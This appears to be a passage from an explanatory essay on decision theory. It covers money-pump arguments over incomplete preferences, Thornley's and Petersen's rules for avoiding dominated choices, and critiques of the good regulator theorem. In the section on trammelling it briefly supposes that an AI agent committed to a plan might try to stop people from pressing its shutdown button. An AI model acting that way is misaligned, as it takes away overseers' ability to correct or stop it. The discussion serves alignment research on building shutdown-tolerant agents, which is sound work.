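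Philosophers have long used small changes like the extra dollar to argue that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which such arguments succeed. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if preferences are complete.

The standard money pump against gaps goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and knows that it will be offered a swap for B and, if it accepts, a second swap from B to A-minus.

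| Swap A for B? | Swap B for A-minus? | Agent ends with | Worse than something it could have had? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No offer | A | No |
| Yes | No | B | No |
| Yes | Yes | A-minus | Yes, it could have kept A |

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but together they cost it a dollar for nothing. This seems to show that gaps lead to dominated strategies.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. The agent can avoid it by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for the album, it refuses A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. It therefore ends with either A or B, and its preferences are as incomplete as before. Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent against every money pump for completeness.

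Thornley proves that a rule like this never makes the agent choose against its own preferences. Suppose an agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could force a choice against the agent's preferences only if the agent preferred Y to Z, Y were worse than X, and Z were not. But if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then by transitivity X is better than Z, which contradicts the assumption that Z is not worse than X. If Y and Z were both worse than X, an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down X.

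The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. An agent without this foresight might still lose the dollar, but we could then attribute the loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

The egg-and-album agent is a counterexample even to the weaker claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. It also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

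### Gustafsson's forcing pump and other replies

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to rule out this escape with a pump that forces the agent to lose. The argument assumes that only options still available affect what it is rational to choose, so swapping the album (B) for A-minus is not irrational, because the agent does not prefer the album to A-minus. Yet making both swaps is irrational, since the agent could have kept A. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational. It follows that an agent should keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B. Gustafsson then constructs a series of offers in which an agent with preferential gaps that follows this rule has to accept a loss.

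Thornley rejects the first principle as a prediction about AI systems. Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, but the argument about AI needs the premise that advanced agents will in fact ignore options they have turned down. An agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't ignore them, and has good reason not to. The precaution is also odd, because an agent that takes it avoids a later choice it could simply make well.

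Other critics objected to the title of Thornley's post. One commenter compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions might fail. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, an online reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses the term broadly enough to cover results that map coherent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem clearly qualifies. The critics have a fair point about the name, and Thornley replies that people may use it as they like. But as he points out, a theorem that fits the broad definition does not establish that advanced agents will become expected utility maximisers to avoid losses.

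A more substantial objection is that decision theory deals only with behaviour. The commenters argue that if an agent always acts consistently with its past choices, its preferences will look complete from outside, however it represents them inside. Thornley replies that the behaviour shows the difference. When the agent swaps A for the album and then refuses A-minus, we learn only that it doesn't strictly prefer either version of the egg to the album. We don't learn that it values them equally, or what it would do if we offered the same items in another order.

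The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which is easy with two offers but could take a lot of memory over a lifetime of them. One commenter suggested that a proof of safety from dominated strategies should account for such demands, and Thornley's proof does not.

### Committees with a veto

Wentworth had already described agents of this kind in *Why Subagents?* (2019), with a different rule for handling gaps: keep what you have unless you prefer the alternative. He showed that such an agent behaves like a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over every change. A committee of two reproduces the preferences over the egg and the album:

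| Option | Egg lover's utility | Album lover's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: egg with a dollar | 2 | 1 |
| A-minus: egg alone | 1 | 0 |
| B: album | 0 | 2 |

Both members would trade A-minus for A. But one of them would veto any trade between the album and either version of the egg, so the committee keeps whichever it has.

Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles, over finitely many options, can be represented by a committee that prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is one for an ordinary utility maximiser.

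The result explains why a financial market, Wentworth's favourite counterexample, can lack a utility function. A market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which can differ between two markets with identical prices. Traders will not spontaneously give each other their wealth, so the market has no preference between the two distributions. Wentworth suspects that people also resemble committees, because what they want often depends on how they reached their current situation.

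However, the rule of keeping what you have is weaker than Thornley's. Suppose the committee holds A and can swap it for the album, then the album for A-plus, the egg with two dollars. The egg lover vetoes the first swap, so the committee ends with A even though both members would have preferred A-plus. Thornley gives this case as a reason to let the agent swap freely between options when it prefers neither, and to forbid only choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

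### Do agents gain by closing their gaps?

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee does better, by its members' own standards, if it agrees in advance to complete its preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
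| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

From time to time someone offers to replace their pizza with another, and each can veto the exchange. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both would gain if the two moves happened equally often. They can arrange this with a contract under which each gives up a veto with a certain probability.

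Suppose they are equally likely to hold mushroom or anchovy, and that one offer will arrive. The offer is anchovy a quarter of the time if they hold mushroom, and pepperoni half the time if they hold anchovy. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/2. The chance of moving from mushroom to anchovy is then 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the chance of moving from anchovy to pepperoni is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. They are as likely as before to end up with anchovy, but a probability of 0.125 has shifted from mushroom to pepperoni. Each gains 0.125 units of expected utility.

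Wentworth and Lorell generalise from a pattern they call *strong incompleteness*, in which an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. The egg and the album fit this pattern. They show that preferences without it fit a utility function, and argue that an agent whose preferences contain it can gain by adding the missing preferences at random, as John and David do. If so, only a utility maximiser's preferences would be stable.

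They present this as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. They must also agree on how likely each offer is. Drawing up contracts can be expensive, and people who keep their true valuations private sometimes fail to agree on a deal that would benefit everyone.

John and David gain because they treat two exchanges as parts of one plan, but an agent might be able to make such plans without completing its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops this idea with a rule for choosing between whole plans. At each step, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable from there and picks any that no alternative dominated at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can use this rule to avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains. The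 result covers agents that plan afresh at every step and agents that work backwards from predictions of their own later choices. For the second kind, it holds very generally under uncertainty. The result is trivial for agents that choose a plan at the start and stick to it.

Even so, such an agent might come to behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. For example, in a variation on Robert's problem, he has no settled view on how to weigh children against old people, and each year he can save ten children, ten old people, or seven of each. No option dominates another. But if he saves ten children this year and ten old people next year, he saves ten of each in total, when he could have saved fourteen of each. So if he spends the first year's money on children and avoids dominated plans, he cannot spend the second year's money entirely on old people, and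 he acts as if he had decided that children matter more.

Petersen replies that we have to look at what the agent could have chosen at the outset. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to walk towards the water. Petersen also proves limits on trammelling when unforeseen choices appear later. If these choices bring no new options, no trammelling occurs. If they do bring new options, and the agent can compare options within classes but not across them, it still chooses freely among at least as many options as there are classes. With eggs and albums, for example, it would remain free to choose between the best egg and the best album.

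Wentworth objected in a comment that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters to both of them because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. An agent that has committed to a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might try to stop anyone from pressing it.

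Robert's case suggests that both are partly right. Over the two years, he has to act roughly as if he had a fixed rate of exchange between children's lives and old people's, or he will waste lives. But his preferences don't determine that rate, and another person with the same preferences could act on a different one. A utility function that fits everything Robert does may therefore fail to predict what the other person chooses.

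### Any behaviour maximises something

The examples so far have assumed that the agent cares about things such as eggs, lives and pizza. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that coherence does not constrain behaviour unless we make some assumption of this kind about what the agent cares about. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that ranks the resulting history above every other history. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches in just that way and 0 to all others.

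The same move makes apparent money pumps harmless. Katja Grace (2021) considers a traveller who pays an airline to fly away from home and then pays it again to fly back. This looks like a money pump, but the traveller wanted the trip. Likewise, someone who trades in a circle may enjoy trading. Shah concludes that coherence arguments need a further assumption to imply that an agent will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. One such assumption is that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake.

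Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can still exert pressure on an agent. The point about histories shows that a coherent agent could do anything, but it doesn't settle what will happen to an agent that already wants certain things and keeps preventing itself from getting them. That agent does worse by its own standards than it could, which gives it, or its designers, a reason to remove the inconsistency. For example, a traveller who wants to be at home but keeps buying tickets because of circular preferences will not usually solve the problem by coming to value the travel itself.

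This argument is plausible for cycles, where the losses are real and recur, but much weaker for gaps. An agent that keeps losing dollars on eggs has a reason to change something, but adopting Thornley's rule would stop the losses just as well as completing its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) answers Shah's objection in another way, by restricting in advance what the agent's utility function can depend on. At each step the agent takes an action, and the action and the current state completely determine the next state. Only the state at a chosen final time has value. Under these assumptions, some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values, where every final state is equally good.

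Suppose a robot in a flat with a hall, a study and a kitchen can reach any room in one step but always stays where it is. If staying in the hall is optimal, the hall must be at least as good as the other two rooms. The same holds for the study and the kitchen, so all three must be equally good. By contrast, a second robot moves from the kitchen to the hall and otherwise stays put. Its policy is optimal if the hall and the study are each worth 1 and the kitchen is worth 0.

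The proof works backwards from the final time. The value of a state at an earlier step is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest such value. If a policy sometimes chooses one state over another and sometimes does the reverse, when both are within reach, the two must have equal value. The final states they lead to must then have equal value too. If a chain of these equalities links all the final states, only the trivial assignment fits. Otherwise, we can group the final states, order the groups by the policy's choices and number them, which gives values that make the policy optimal.

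Wentworth and Lorell point out that the result depends on giving no value to earlier steps. If we could reward the robot for each step, we could choose rewards that make any policy optimal, as Shah said. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a nontrivial constraint when an agent acts to achieve things far removed from its immediate actions. The theorem doesn't involve traders or money pumps, and they expect it to extend to approximately optimal policies.

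Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't close Thornley's gap, however. A robot that has no preference between any two rooms can stay put forever without ending up in a room it likes less than one it could have reached. The proof takes these choices as evidence that the rooms are equally good, which is the inference Thornley disputes. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their theorem concerns only the preferences that choices reveal. A commenter on their post separately objects that, even if agents with goals about distant outcomes are the dangerous ones, we still need an argument that training will produce them. According to Harris's summary of his work, the philosopher Adam Bales similarly denies that we could predict an AI system's behaviour merely from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

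### What remains for as-if models

Some as-if models remain even without completeness. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms yield a set of ways to calculate expected utility, rather than a single probability function and a single utility function. The value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world in these calculations, but at least one of them uses an ordinary pair of probabilities and utilities.

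A gap in an agent's preferences can mean that an observer can attribute only a range of probabilities to it, instead of a single probability. Suppose the caretaker who compared a mild night with the results of ten coin tosses has no preference between staking a prize on a mild night and staking it on any set of 280 to 340 of the 1,024 possible results. An observer can then attribute to the caretaker any probability of a mild night between about 0.27 and 0.33. In other cases, such as the egg and the album, the gap is only in what the agent wants, and the observer may still be able to attribute a single set of probabilities.

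The toy theorem does not address this point because it involves no uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say they would like to derive probabilities as well as values, but that their proof fails when the agent is unsure which state it is in.

The agents that avoid dominated strategies seem to know a good deal about their world. Thornley's agent foresees the offers it will get, and Petersen's compares plans by where they lead. The proofs assume this knowledge, so they aren't evidence that agents must have it. Petersen even shows that, without uncertainty, an agent with no foresight can avoid every money pump that would force it to lose, provided its preferences contain no cycles of the relevant kind. Thornley's rule does require the agent to remember the options it has refused, but this record of its own past need not contain anything about how its environment works.

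## What did Conant and Ashby prove about good regulators?

The coherence theorems start from an agent's choices and leave open how well its beliefs match its surroundings. Conant and Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, started from control instead. Crutchfield recounts in *Requisite Complexity* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the field in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine".

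In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) asked whether the designer of a complex regulator, such as a system for directing traffic around an airport, has to build a model of what the regulator controls. They concluded that the model, which engineers had treated as optional, was necessary, and that a brain must therefore model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

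Many researchers have relied on this conclusion, but Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists works in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that cite the theorem as proof that good control requires an internal model. One, from 2013, uses "model" to mean a representation that lets the brain simulate possible futures. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem bears on consciousness but accepts that regulation requires internal models.

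### The set-up

The theorem concerns three quantities. The system's state, S, takes each of its possible values with a fixed probability. The regulator takes an action, R, which may depend on S and may involve chance. Together, S and R determine an outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. In the proof, however, R matters only through its effect on Z, so we can treat R as an action and the regulator as a policy.

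The natural definition of success is that the outcome belongs to some set of good outcomes, such as hits. Conant and Ashby begin with this definition but replace it with one on which a regulator succeeds if it minimizes the *entropy* of Z. They chose entropy because it applies even to outcomes we can only classify, such as the species of fish a trawler catches.

Entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made central to the study of information, measures how uncertain an outcome is. An outcome with probability p counts for log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy is the average over all outcomes:

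H(Z) = the sum, over all outcomes z, of p(z) × log₂(1/p(z)).

If three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, they carry 1, 2 and 2 bits, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is also the average number of yes-or-no questions we need to identify the outcome. We first ask whether it is the most likely one, and half the time we need a second question to tell the other two apart. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0.

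Suppose a dial has three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and starts at 0. A disturbance turns it S steps, where S is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. The regulator sees S and turns the dial R more steps. The final position is Z = S + R modulo 3, where "modulo 3" means that the dial returns to 0 after 2.

| State S | Probability | Outcome if R is always 0 | Action that cancels S | Outcome if R cancels S |
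|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A regulator that always takes action 0 passes the whole disturbance on to the outcome and leaves 1.5 bits of entropy. Always taking action 1 or always taking action 2 leaves the same entropy, because it only changes which position is most likely. A regulator that cancels the disturbance leaves 0 bits, the lowest possible value.

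### The proof

Conant and Ashby first prove that, in any state that can occur, all the actions an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in some such state a regulator sometimes took an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. One of these outcomes must be at least as likely as the other across all states. The regulator could take the action that leads to this outcome a little more often, and the other action a little less often. That would move probability from the less likely outcome to the likelier one without changing the probability of any other outcome. Such a move always lowers entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.

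Moving a small amount of probability from an outcome with probability q to one with probability p changes the entropy at a rate of log₂(q/p). This rate is negative when p is larger than q, so the entropy falls. If p and q are equal, the rate is zero at first but becomes negative as soon as any probability moves, so the entropy falls in that case too.

For example, suppose the dial's regulator cancels the disturbance in states 0 and 1 but tosses a coin to choose between actions 1 and 2 in state 2. The dial ends at 0 with probability 7/8 and at 1 with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of about 0.54 bits. The regulator can reduce the entropy to 0 by always taking action 1 in state 2.

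An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that have the same effect. Suppose the dial's regulator also has an action 3, which turns the dial all the way round and so has the same effect as action 0. A regulator that tosses a coin between actions 0 and 3 in state 0, and otherwise cancels the disturbance, still leaves no entropy in the outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. We can remove it by picking one of the equivalent actions for each state and always taking it. The probabilities of the outcomes stay the same, so the regulator remains optimal, and its action is now a function, or mapping, of the state. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always has this form.

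The proof is sound. Conant and Ashby simplify it by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same probability distribution over outcomes. This assumption is false for the dial, which a regulator could hold at 0, 1 or 2 equally well, but neither step of the proof depends on it.

### Why call the function a model?

Conant and Ashby admit that they found "model" hard to define. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model. A relief map of Switzerland that exaggerates the heights presumably is too, and an underground map that shows only how the stations connect may be one as well. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and they remark that one could make a title like theirs true by adjusting the definitions.

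Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator is a model of a system if its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping". The dial's cancelling regulator qualifies because the table gives its action for each state.

In their abstract, Conant and Ashby make the stronger claim that the regulator must be *isomorphic* with the system. An isomorphism pairs the elements of two structures one to one and preserves the relations between them, so we can reconstruct either structure from the other. A *homomorphism* also preserves relations but may merge elements. For example, labelling every whole number "odd" or "even" is a homomorphism for addition. We can tell from the labels alone that two odd numbers have an even sum, but we can't recover the numbers.

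Conant and Ashby proved only that a function from states to actions exists, and a function may assign the same action to several states. The dial's regulator takes a different action for each state, so someone who sees it take action 2 can tell that the disturbance was 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a forum post from 2022, points out that a constant function passes the same test for any system. An isomorphism has to work in both directions, and we can't compute the state from a constant.

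The relation in Conant and Ashby's theorem may be weaker than the word "homomorphism" suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the intuition behind the word as a model that behaves like a coarse-grained version of the thing it models. Conant and Ashby discuss a definition for machines that would capture this, which requires corresponding states and inputs to lead to corresponding next states. But they compare the relation in their theorem to a looser definition, which treats machines as black boxes and ignores their internal states. A regulator can therefore satisfy the theorem without reproducing anything about how the system changes over time.

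### When the best regulator ignores the system

Now suppose we disconnect the dial from the disturbance, so that only the regulator turns it and Z = R. The states and their probabilities stay the same. Any variation in the action now becomes variation in the outcome. A regulator that copies the state leaves 1.5 bits of entropy, while one that always takes action 0 leaves none.

| Regulator | Entropy if Z = S + R modulo 3 | Entropy if Z = R |
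|---|---|---|
| Always take action 0 | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Cancel the disturbance | 0 bits | 1.5 bits |

Every optimal regulator of the disconnected dial takes the same action in all three states. The theorem still holds, because a constant action is a function of the state, but this "model" contains no information about the state. Richens and Everitt mean cases like this when they say that the function could be trivial.

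Thobani gives another example, in which a golfer putts on ground that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of where the hole is, but the angle doesn't represent the hole or anything else.

Defenders of the theorem could reply that the regulator can ignore the system in these examples because nothing needs regulating. That is reasonable, but it means that whether a regulator needs a model depends on the task. Conant and Ashby's conditions do not distinguish tasks that need a model from tasks that don't, and their title covers every good regulator.

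### Every good regulator, or only some?

The title also overstates the result in another way. Conant and Ashby note that regulators that aren't models may be just as successful as the simplest ones, but describe such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Virgo and colleagues credit the mathematician John Baez, in 2016, and Wentworth, in 2021, with pointing out that the paper therefore doesn't prove what its title claims. Thobani says the proof shows that if a good regulator exists, then *some* good regulator is a function of the state.

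"Simplest" also has a narrow meaning here, which is that no randomness remains in the action once we know the state. By this measure, a regulator that always does the same thing is as simple as one that follows a table with a million different entries. Thobani adds that a regulator without noise might be harder to build than one with a little noise.

This objection is correct, but it matters less than the example of the constant regulator. The theorem leaves out only those optimal regulators that choose at random between actions with the same effect. Including them would not make the conclusion more interesting, because the regulators the theorem does cover need not be models in the ordinary sense.

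### A regulator that already sees the state

A more serious problem, which Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is that Conant and Ashby's proof covers a different case from the one they describe. They introduce a regulator that receives information about the disturbance and has to respond to it. But in the proof, the regulator's action depends directly on the state of the system, as if the regulator could see that state perfectly.

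A regulator that already has the system's state doesn't need to reconstruct it. Suppose the disturbance now turns the dial in the opposite direction, so that Z = R − S modulo 3. The regulator can then hold the dial still by copying the state from its input to its output, which a plain wire could do. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the wire would be a model of the system.

Without any information about S, the regulator of the original dial cannot bring the entropy below 1.5 bits, which it can achieve by always taking action 0. The whole reduction from 1.5 bits to 0 therefore depends on the assumption that the regulator sees the state.

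Wentworth shows that the argument also works for a regulator that sees only an input from which it could work out the state exactly. An optimal regulator without needless randomness then behaves *as if* it first reconstructed the state and then acted on it, but it could instead go straight from inputs to actions, like the heating controller with a stored list of starting times. Later versions of the theorem, including one in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, relax the original assumptions further.

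The thermostat shows how little the definition requires. *From Maps to Metabolism* counts it as containing a model of the room's temperature "in the relevant sense". If that sense is Conant and Ashby's, it means that whether the boiler is on depends on the temperature and not on chance. Conant and Ashby were more interested in another kind of regulator. A thermostat reacts only after the temperature has drifted, so it can never remove all the variation. They contrast this with a cow in a stream of icy air. Its nervous system senses the cold at the skin and reacts before the blood cools, so the blood temperature rises without falling first. This kind of regulation can in principle be perfect. The theorem applies equally to both kinds of regulator, so it can't confirm the intuition that this sort of anticipation requires a model.

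### Steady but bad outcomes

An outcome with low entropy is predictable, but not necessarily good. A heating system that keeps a house at 35 degrees all year has an entropy of 0 bits, so it scores better than one that holds the house at 20 degrees half the time and 21 degrees the other half, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Erdogan's blog note *good regulator theorem* (2021) observes that if the outcome is what an agent sees, the agent could even succeed by closing its eyes.

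Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was keeping the outcome steady, and that where to hold it was a matter of choice. This fits the dial, where a regulator that can hold position 2 can just as easily hold position 0, but not a system that can be steady only in a bad state.

Erdogan suggests redefining success as maximising the chance of reaching a chosen goal, and expects the theorem to still hold. It does, and the proof is even shorter. In each state, at least one action gives the best chance of reaching the goal, and a regulator that always takes the same best action in a given state is a function of the state. This easily repairs the definition of success, but it also shows that the conclusion depends little on anything particular to regulation. Any agent that can see the state and wants the best result in each one has no need to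 choose at random.

### One step and no memory

The theorem covers a single state, a single action and a single outcome. Erdogan compares this with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning methods can be *model-based*, meaning they predict what would happen after each possible action, or *model-free*, meaning they learn what to do without making such predictions. Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean just a policy. Model-free methods also learn policies, so they would have models by this definition, and the theorem doesn't show which kind of method an agent needs.

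We can't recover a description of the dial from the cancelling regulator's policy, even though the regulator is perfect. Someone who could predict the dial would know the outcome of all nine combinations of state and action, but the policy contains only three of them. If we know that the regulator holds the dial still, we can infer that these three combinations lead to the same outcome. We learn nothing about the other six or about how often each state occurs.

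Conant and Ashby did consider time. They say that their general account of regulation allows for memory if we define the variables suitably, and that the probabilities of the states may change slowly, in which case the best function may change too. For example, suppose that in state A the regulator can choose between two outcomes, while state B always produces one of them and state C always produces the other. To keep entropy low, the regulator should respond to A with whichever outcome is already more likely, so its best choice depends on whether B is more common than C, and switches if C becomes the more common of the two.

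Conant and Ashby conclude that a changing system needs a changing model. But their proof only identifies the best function for each set of probabilities. It doesn't explain how a regulator could discover that the probabilities had changed, which would require remembering past states and learning from them.

These limits are why *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which tries to define world models for neural networks, treats the 1970 paper as inspiration rather than a usable result. It considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, likewise reports complaints that "model" and "goodness" are loosely defined and that the proof does not clearly deliver the headline claim. There is also practical evidence against the 1970 paper's title, though it does not contradict the theorem. Virgo and colleagues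 note that artificial life researchers, who build simple artificial creatures to study how living things behave, have produced many that perform tasks with apparently no model inside.

### What the theorem does establish

Conant and Ashby point out that the theorem limits the search for the best regulator to functions from states to actions. For the dial, that leaves 27 candidates instead of infinitely many rules that choose actions partly at random.

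This is less obvious for entropy than for expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility and can see the state can choose the best action in each state separately. With entropy, the value of an outcome depends on how often it occurs in other states, so the best choice in one state depends on the choices made in others, as the example with A, B and C shows. Random choice might have helped to balance these choices, but the proof shows that it doesn't.

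In some tasks, the regulator must also respond to the state. If it must hold the outcome constant, and no single action produces that outcome in both of two states, it must act differently in each. For the original dial, this applies to every pair of states, so the action must carry all 1.5 bits of information about the disturbance. A regulator that lacks this information cannot succeed, however it works inside. But a relabelled set of wires, a stored table or a simulation of the dial could each turn that information into the right action.

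## What has to be added before good regulation requires a model?

A wire that copies the state satisfies Conant and Ashby's theorem because the regulator has all the information it needs when it acts. Wentworth removes this advantage in two steps. He first gives the regulator imperfect information about the system, then requires it to store that information before it receives the input that determines how the information will be used.

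### A blurred view and a costly memory

In the first step, set out in Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the regulator receives an observation from which it can only estimate the state, and it tries to maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The *posterior* is the probability of each state given the observation. If two observations give the same posterior, every action has the same expected utility after either one, so a regulator without needless variation acts the same way in both cases. It behaves as if it worked out the posterior and chose its action from that alone.

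*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result to entropy, but stresses that the theorem concerns only behaviour. Any internal structure that produces the right actions is allowed, and a constant action can still be optimal.

The second step adds a memory. Suppose a caretaker looks at the sky at dusk and leaves a note for the night porter, who can't see the sky. Later, the porter receives a message that specifies which job to do but contains no information about the weather. The caretaker and the porter together are the regulator, and the note is its memory.

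The night will be either cold or mild. The caretaker sees a clear sky half the time, patchy cloud a quarter of the time and haze a quarter of the time. The chance of a cold night is 0.9 after a clear sky and 0.6 after patchy cloud or haze. One possible job is to set the boiler for a cold or a mild night, with one point for the right setting. Cold is the better guess whatever the sky looked like, so the note could be blank for this job.

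The other job is to decide whether to cover some seedlings. Covering them is worth 1 on a cold night, leaving them uncovered is worth 3 on a mild night, and a wrong choice is worth 0.

| What the porter learns from the note | Chance of cold | Value of covering | Value of leaving open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Patchy cloud or haze | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

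A porter who can tell a clear sky from patchy cloud or haze covers the seedlings after a clear sky and leaves them open otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.05. With a blank note, the porter averages 0.75 whatever they do. Merging the two posteriors therefore lowers the average by 0.3 whenever this job comes up. Merging patchy cloud with haze does not lower performance on any job that depends only on the night's temperature, because the same actions are best after both. The shortest note that allows the best performance has two possible messages, one for each posterior.

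Wentworth's proof generalises both halves of the example. He calls a set of tasks rich enough if, for any two different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one task. If the regulator's memory were the same for both posteriors, it would have to act the same way in that task, and its action would be suboptimal after one of the observations. An optimal regulator therefore needs different memories for different posteriors. Observations that lead to the same posterior have the same best actions in every task, so a memory that distinguished them would store more than the regulator needs. The smallest sufficient memory therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior.

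With only two states, bets at every possible odds are rich enough to separate any two different posteriors. Suppose a correct guess of cold pays 1 − t and a correct guess of mild pays t. The porter should then guess cold exactly when its probability is above t, so a bet with t between two posteriors requires a different guess for each. The decision about the seedlings is equivalent to a bet with t = 0.75.

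This theorem, unlike the 1970 one, reaches a conclusion about something inside the regulator. Wentworth lists four conditions for it:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it acts.
- Storage is costly enough that the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can select among a rich enough set of tasks.

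Without the third condition, the caretaker could leave a photograph of the sky. The porter could work out the posterior from it, as could anyone looking at the sky itself, but nothing in the photograph would represent a probability. Even with the condition, the caretaker could write only "1" or "2" on the note, and only the porter's instructions would connect these marks to the chance of a cold night. The model is then partly in the memory and partly in the rules for using it.

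The note is a model of the state of the night, but it carries no information about what the boiler does to the house, so it would not count as a world model by the standard of Richens and colleagues.

A neural network resembles the regulator in Wentworth's theorem because it stores what it learns from training in its weights and only later receives the inputs it has to handle. But the theorem assumes exact optimality and the smallest possible memory, and ordinary training guarantees neither. The theorem therefore does not establish the conclusion, drawn by a commenter on Wentworth's post, that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. Nayebi drops the assumption of optimality and derives belief-like memory from low average regret.

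### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Within a few years of Conant and Ashby's paper, control engineers had a more precise result about regulators that remove an error completely, even when the equipment changes slightly.

Suppose a room would be at 10 degrees without heating, and each unit of heat raises it by 2 degrees within the hour. The target is 20 degrees. A controller that supplies heat in proportion to the present shortfall cannot hold the target, because it supplies no heat when the shortfall is zero. An *integral controller* instead keeps a running total, in this example by adding a quarter of the shortfall to its heat setting every hour.

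| Hour | Heat setting | Temperature | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.375 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The shortfall halves every hour. When it reaches zero, the setting stays at 5 without further input. If the radiator then deteriorates, so that each unit of heat adds only 1.6 degrees, the controller raises its setting to 6.25 and the room returns to 20. A device that instead measured the cold and calculated the heat from the old figure of 2 would have kept the room at exactly 20 degrees before the change, but would now leave it at 18 indefinitely.

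The disturbance here is constant, and the controller's setting also stays constant whenever the error is zero. In this sense, the controller contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell in a regular daily wave, the controller could not fully cancel it, because the setting would always lag behind. To cancel the wave exactly, a controller of this kind needs a component that can itself oscillate once a day.

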